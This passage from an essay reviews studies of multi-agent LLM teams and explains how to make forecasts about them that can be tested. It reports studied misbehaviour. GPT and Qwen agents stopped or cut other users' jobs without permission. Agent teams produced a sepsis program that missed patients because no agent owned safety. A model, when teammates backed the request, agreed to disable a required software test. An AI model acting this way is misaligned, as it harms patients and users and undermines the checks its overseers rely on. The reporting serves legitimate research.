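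ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as one agent and still scored lower, partly because discussion could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Fu and colleagues tracked 371 arithmetic problems in one run and found that 36 answers changed from right to wrong between the first agent's answer and the final one, while only 6 changed from wrong to right. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen are harder to judge because they used less than half the single agent's tokens and might have done better with as many.

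The order changed on GAIA, where Jarvis solved 15 more tasks than the single agent. With another model, Qwen3-32B, all six designs did worse than one agent on the same tasks. A design that helps one model can evidently hurt another, though these were single runs.

Fu and colleagues then tested a workflow in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on GAIA, still using GPT-4.1 as the model. This workflow creates agents and assigns their roles during the task instead of following a fixed plan. It solved 66.7% of the tasks, far more than Jarvis, and used about a sixth as many tokens. This is strong evidence that the older designs didn't reach the limit of what teams of the same model can do.

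The Claude Code result is weaker evidence that the additional agents caused the improvement. Claude Code had its own software and limits on how long it could work, and the researchers didn't test one agent alone in it for comparison.

Researchers can also study how teams fail by reading records of their work. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records from seven systems running older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Expert annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

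The categories help a developer decide what to repair, but they don't measure how many failures result from adding an agent, because a single agent can also misunderstand its instructions or stop without checking its work. To measure that, researchers would need to classify the single agent's failures on the same tasks and see which kinds become more common in a team.

### One agent for everyone or one each

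The agents in those studies all worked toward one result. In Paliskara and colleagues' *Worse Together*, published in November 2026 on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, copies of one model served different people who had to share something. In the four settings, researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers had to get their changes into a program before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at an already full clinic, and groups ordered food or booked lodging together.

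The experiment compared a team in which each person had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone. These are the scores for two of the five models when the teams could send messages, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| What people shared | Claude Opus 5, one agent for all | Claude Opus 5, one agent each | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent each |
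|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

With the computing budget, many agents in the larger teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, a drop from nearly three active agents per team to fewer than two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

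The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another person's job without permission about four to seven times per run on average, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a test that measured only the total would have rewarded agents for behavior that their users would probably resent.

A lack of information explains only some of the losses. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams at the clinic failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often booked a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Opus 5 teams also did better at the clinic when the agents couldn't message each other and relied on the shared calendar and patient notes.

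Different remedies worked in different settings:

- For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead helped, and one told to rank jobs by value beat the single agent in groups of four and eight, though not sixteen.
- For the release deadline, it was enough to tell Opus 5 agents the order of priority. Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told which change to drop.
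- At the clinic, three instructions raised the team's success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. The agents had to book a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call.
- For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This rescued more failed orders than simply running the task again.

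At the clinic, the improved teams did better than the single agent, but the single agent hadn't received the new instructions. The result shows that much of the loss was avoidable, but not whether a team would still do worse than an equally well-instructed single agent.

Wei Dai's argument that copies would coordinate cheaply doesn't cover these agents, which had the same dispositions but each served a different person.

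### When safety is nobody's task

Agents that share a loyalty can still behave differently in a team than alone. In an earlier experiment, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, teams reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens and how to prevent it, using five Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

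In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

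A single agent tended to favor catching cases, while a team of a manager and eight programmers gave more weight to cost. With Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so they missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

In another task, agents built a program that recommends news articles and had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone therefore doesn't predict how its team will behave, and neither does its team's behavior on a different task.

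Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less to prevent harm because others could act. Each programmer wrote one part, and often nobody tested the complete program on patient data. When agents noticed that the program was missing cases, they were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone. Staying within an assigned task is usually sensible, since an agent that changes other people's work can also cause harm.

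To test this explanation, the researchers checked whether any agent in each run tested the complete program, noticed the harm, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in these three respects, the difference was 4 points and could have been due to chance. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every label, which should have limited any resulting bias. In the news task, the same behavior clearly explained the gap only for Opus 4.7.

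Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but not others. Having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, didn't close the gap. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety didn't close it either, and nothing determined which of them should act, as with the billion-dollar telegram.

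The most reliable remedy was for the manager to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and also write a document describing what the whole program had to achieve. In the sepsis task, this brought teams of all five models back to about the level of a single agent. In the news task, teams came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

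A safety lead made it more likely that someone would test the complete program and fix it. The document had little effect on testing but seems to have made the programmers' own choices more cautious. A similar pair of changes, with an ethics lead instead of a safety lead, also worked best for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing business proposals.

Newer models can also become less cautious when teammates press them. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a teammate asked a model to approve turning off a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed in 22% of runs. When four, eight or sixteen teammates backed the request, it agreed in 43% to 48%. With fifteen neutral teammates, it agreed in 8%, so the increase came from the teammates' support, not the size of the team. Claude Fable 5.1's agreement rate rose from 0% to 11% when sixteen teammates backed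 the request, and three other models never agreed.

One of the supporting messages pointed out that all sixteen teammates agreed. If the sixteen were copies whose judgments had a correlation of 0.9, their agreement would provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent opinions.

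## Testing a forecast about an AI collective

Suppose an engineer knows that one AI agent needs 40 hours to write a certain program, and she wants to estimate how long sixteen copies would take. She pictures herself as one of sixteen diligent workers, divides 40 by 16 and gets 2.5 hours. Running the team would test her intuition only if she first states it precisely enough that a result could contradict it. Otherwise, if the agents delivered a program in three hours that failed half its tests, or a good one at ten times the expected cost, she could persuade herself that she had foreseen either result.

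### What to write down

A testable forecast names the task, the size of the team, the budget and the measure of success. For example, a forecaster might consider sixteen copies of one version of a model, with identical instructions, a machine each and a shared budget of $5,000. She could predict how long they will take to get their shared program to pass 95% of a fixed set of tests. To find out what the other fifteen agents add, she also needs to test a single agent with the same $5,000 budget.

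An agent may not use all the resources it is given. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran two trials, each giving agents six days and $3,000 in AI credits to answer the central question of a different unpublished paper. Both runs ended with more than half the money unspent, and the original papers' authors rejected both results. The engineer should therefore record what the agents spent as well as what they could have spent.

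She then makes a separate forecast for each of the four steps in her reasoning. Because the workers are AI agents and not copies of her, she predicts one agent's behavior instead of her own.

| Step | Her forecast | How she can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | 90% sure that one agent will take 30 to 55 hours | Run one agent several times |
| Projection | 70% sure that most copies will start on the same part of the program | Start twenty copies separately and compare their first choices |
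| Composition | 60% sure that the agents' parts will work the first time they combine them | Test the combined program |
| Scaling | 90% sure that sixteen agents will take 2 to 4 hours | Time the team |

If the team takes 14 hours, the separate forecasts help her find the mistake. If she was right that a lone agent would take about 40 hours and that the copies would choose alike, she must have misjudged how their work would fit together or how the time would change with team size.

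The record should also include details of the setup. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that includes the exact model version, the full text of every instruction, the randomness settings, the token and retry limits, and the rules for discarding failed runs. Researchers also state how many versions of the instructions they tried beforehand. Agents are easy to rerun, so a forecaster who dislikes the first result can change a sentence in the instructions and repeat the test until her prediction comes true.

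The engineer can prove when she made the forecast, without revealing it early, by publishing a hash of the file before the run and the file itself afterwards. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Abrahamsson and colleagues locked their plans with hashes before the two researchers who had built the experiment exchanged results. The engineer should also say how many forecasts she has locked, because someone who locks ten different predictions can later reveal only the one that came true.

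### 2.5 hours or 14

Dividing by sixteen assumes that the team needs no more labor than one agent. In the LEGO experiments, doubling a team from two people to four raised total labor by 54%. Going from one agent to sixteen takes four doublings. If each had the same effect, the team would need:

40 × 1.54⁴ ≈ 225 agent-hours

With sixteen agents working at once, that is about 14 hours, more than five times her first answer.

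The calculation shows only how much the answer depends on an assumption the engineer may not have noticed making. Its result of 14 hours is unsuitable as a forecast because it extrapolates a finding for two and four people over three more doublings, then applies it to AI agents.

A figure measured in a pilot with two and four agents should replace the borrowed one. If two agents take 30.8 hours, which is what a 54% increase in labor would give, the cause might be overhead that recurs each time the number of agents doubles, a part of the job that the agents can't divide, or time that each pair spends communicating. All three explanations fit the result for two agents, but they imply different times for sixteen. The table gives elapsed hours, with two more favorable cases for comparison.

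| Assumption | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work divides perfectly | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Each doubling adds 10% to labor | 40 | 22 | 12.1 | 3.7 |
| Each doubling adds 54% to labor | 40 | 30.8 | 23.7 | 14.1 |
| Part of the job can't be divided | 40 | 30.8 | 26.2 | 22.8 |
| Every pair has to talk | 40 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 164.5 |

If every pair has to talk, four agents take longer than one, and she would see this immediately in the pilot. The two assumptions above that one give such similar results that she would need to run the four-agent team several times to tell them apart.

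A pilot can't reveal problems that appear only in larger teams, and it may be expensive. If labor rose by 54% with each doubling of the team, single runs with one, two and four agents would use about 196 agent-hours in total, nearly as many as the sixteen-agent run. She could save money by using a smaller program for the pilot, but it might be harder to divide among agents than the real one.

### Keeping score

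The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event probability p scores (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. The engineer's 60% forecast that the parts will work together scores 0.16 if they do and 0.36 if they don't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose she believes the chance is q but reports p. The score she expects is:

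q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when p equals q. She can't expect to do better by exaggerating her confidence or by hedging.

For time and cost, she can divide the forecast by the actual result. If the team takes 14 hours, her forecast of 2.5 hours has a ratio of 0.18. To combine several projects, she should average the logarithms of the ratios. Suppose one forecast is half the true time and another is double it. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that she tends to guess too high. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1.

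A single result is weak evidence about her judgment, since even a well-founded 60% forecast should fail four times in ten. A run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence, because if she were equally likely to guess too high or too low, eight independent forecasts would all be too low only one time in 256.

Even that wouldn't show that imagining herself in the team caused the error. She could test this by asking several colleagues for forecasts. A random half would imagine themselves as the agents, and the rest would take the outside view, starting from similar past projects. If the first group gave lower ratios, self-simulation would be at least partly responsible.

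### Key presses and professors

Economists have tested expert intuition in a similar way. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes under eighteen conditions, which differed in pay or other motivation, such as comparison with other workers. They showed academic experts the results of three conditions, and 208 of the experts predicted the other fifteen. DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at the full results until they had collected the forecasts.

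The average forecast correlated closely with the results (0.77) and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts greatly improved accuracy. Academic rank and citations didn't improve accuracy, although the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. A forecaster's accuracy on one condition was a more useful guide to their accuracy on the others, especially among nonexperts.

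Students and online workers predicted people's point totals less accurately than the experts did, but ranked the conditions about as well. An engineer who can't tell whether sixteen agents will take 3 hours or 14 might still correctly predict which of two team designs will be faster. Kim and colleagues' fitted formula was likewise better for choosing a design than for predicting its score.

The engineer would therefore benefit from showing several people the pilot results and averaging their forecasts. But averaging only removes errors that people don't share. Also, the experts were predicting how individuals respond to incentives, so they didn't have to consider whether one worker's output would fit with another's.

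### Developers who felt faster

Experience with a task doesn't guarantee a good forecast about it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use it.

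| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, predicting | 38% less |
| Developers, before each task | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers could tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual completion times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they misjudged how the tools affected their speed, and still did after finishing the work. Someone watching sixteen busy agents could get a similarly false impression of speed, so she should time the work.

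METR offered about a third of the experts up to $100 and the rest up to $50, and reduced each payment by the square of the expert's error. This resembles the Brier score, but the payment couldn't fall below zero, so experts could sometimes expect to earn more by giving an answer they didn't believe.

The 19% slowdown was uncertain, with a range from 2% to 39%, and it applies to early-2025 tools used on large, mature projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's follow-up, which suggests that the effect has since reversed. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, although the ranges for both estimates included zero change.

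METR considers these new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks for the same reason. AI agents don't refuse to work alone, so an experiment comparing one agent with sixteen can avoid this problem.

### How many copies of you?

METR has also asked people a question very close to the one about thirty copies. For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), METR surveyed 349 technical workers. It asked them how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as their last month's, and how many copies of them, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

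If a worker would have needed three months without AI, three copies of her could do the same work in one month only if they lost no time to coordination, so she should ask for more than three. METR expected answers about copies to be higher for this reason, but didn't clearly find that they were. Perhaps many people divide the work among their copies and forget the time needed to combine the results.

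The evidence is weak, though. Respondents may have wanted their answers to agree, and copies who worked on separate tasks might lose little time. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group it examined. They may have become more cautious because they knew how far off the developers' estimates were in 2025. METR leans weakly toward this explanation, but its staff may also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work.

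### Predictions about teams of agents

Researchers often have expectations about how a team of agents will perform, but they have rarely recorded and scored them. In *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, Kanamarlapudi and K (2026) report four predictions they made before comparing twelve ways of organizing models to design software. The experiment had 520 runs, and other models graded each design out of 5.

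The researchers' boldest prediction was that, on complex tasks, merging three independent designs would work 15% to 25% better than having one agent revise its own work. Instead, the three merging methods averaged 3.66, 3.75 and 4.33 over all the tasks, compared with 4.50 for the single agent. The researchers had misjudged how the designs would combine. The merging agent read about 25,000 tokens and wrote only about 5,000, so it condensed three complete designs into one incomplete one.

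The scale also left little room for the predicted improvement. A 15% improvement on 4.50 would be 5.18, which is above the maximum score. Unless the single agent did much worse on complex tasks than it did overall, even perfect merged designs would have fallen short of the prediction. A quick check of the best possible result can catch this problem before anyone runs the experiment.

Kanamarlapudi and K also expected a panel of specialist reviewers to beat a generalist by 10% to 15%, but the difference was less than 2%. They thought teams would help mainly with complex designs, but the best teams beat the single agent on simple ones too.

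The researchers themselves reported these predictions. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. No larger collection of scored forecasts about AI teams seems to exist, so it is unclear whether AI researchers usually expect too much or too little of such teams.

Experts' predictions about other AI experiments give little reason to trust expertise alone. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers judged which of two ideas in their own area would work better. Majority votes of five researchers were right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. A model trained on past results was right for 64.4%. With so few pairs, the researchers' true accuracy could be above 60%.

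### When the model or the wording changes

A forecaster who learns how one model's teams behave may have to relearn this for the next model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An engineer who had adjusted her forecasts to fit Opus 4.6 could easily underestimate Fable 5.

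The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the model. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of models, instructions and methods of analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong opposite effect, so a researcher could have reported either one by choosing which combination to publish.

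Abrahamsson and colleagues found that a single sentence can switch coordination on or off. In their replication of the main study, one model's coordination rate was also 28 percentage points lower than in the original. The engineer should therefore test several reasonable wordings, or limit her forecast to the exact setup she recorded.

Published results are also a selective record of what teams can do. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for review, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. Someone who takes an outside view based on announcements alone will count the successes without knowing the number of attempts.

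Even independent evaluators may be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. Outside forecasters can't use that evidence, though its removal doesn't mean it was unfavorable to Anthropic.

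### Asking a model about its copies

The engineer could ask the model itself how sixteen copies would work together, which would be another self-simulation. The model might know more than she does about its own habits, but in the experiment by Hayler and colleagues, models that knew their partner was a copy relied on conventions they didn't share.

Models can partly predict the results of AI experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

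All five models predicted smaller changes than occurred, which Bansal and colleagues call underestimation. But some of this underestimation is reasonable, because a forecaster who can explain only half of the variation should predict less extreme changes than those that actually occur.

Three of the models had proposed the changes, and none was noticeably more optimistic about its own ideas than the other models were, so a model may be able to judge its own work without favoring it. But Bansal and colleagues asked about the effects of changes to a program, not about what a group of copies would choose to do. The engineer can measure those choices by starting twenty copies separately and recording which part of the program each one works on first.
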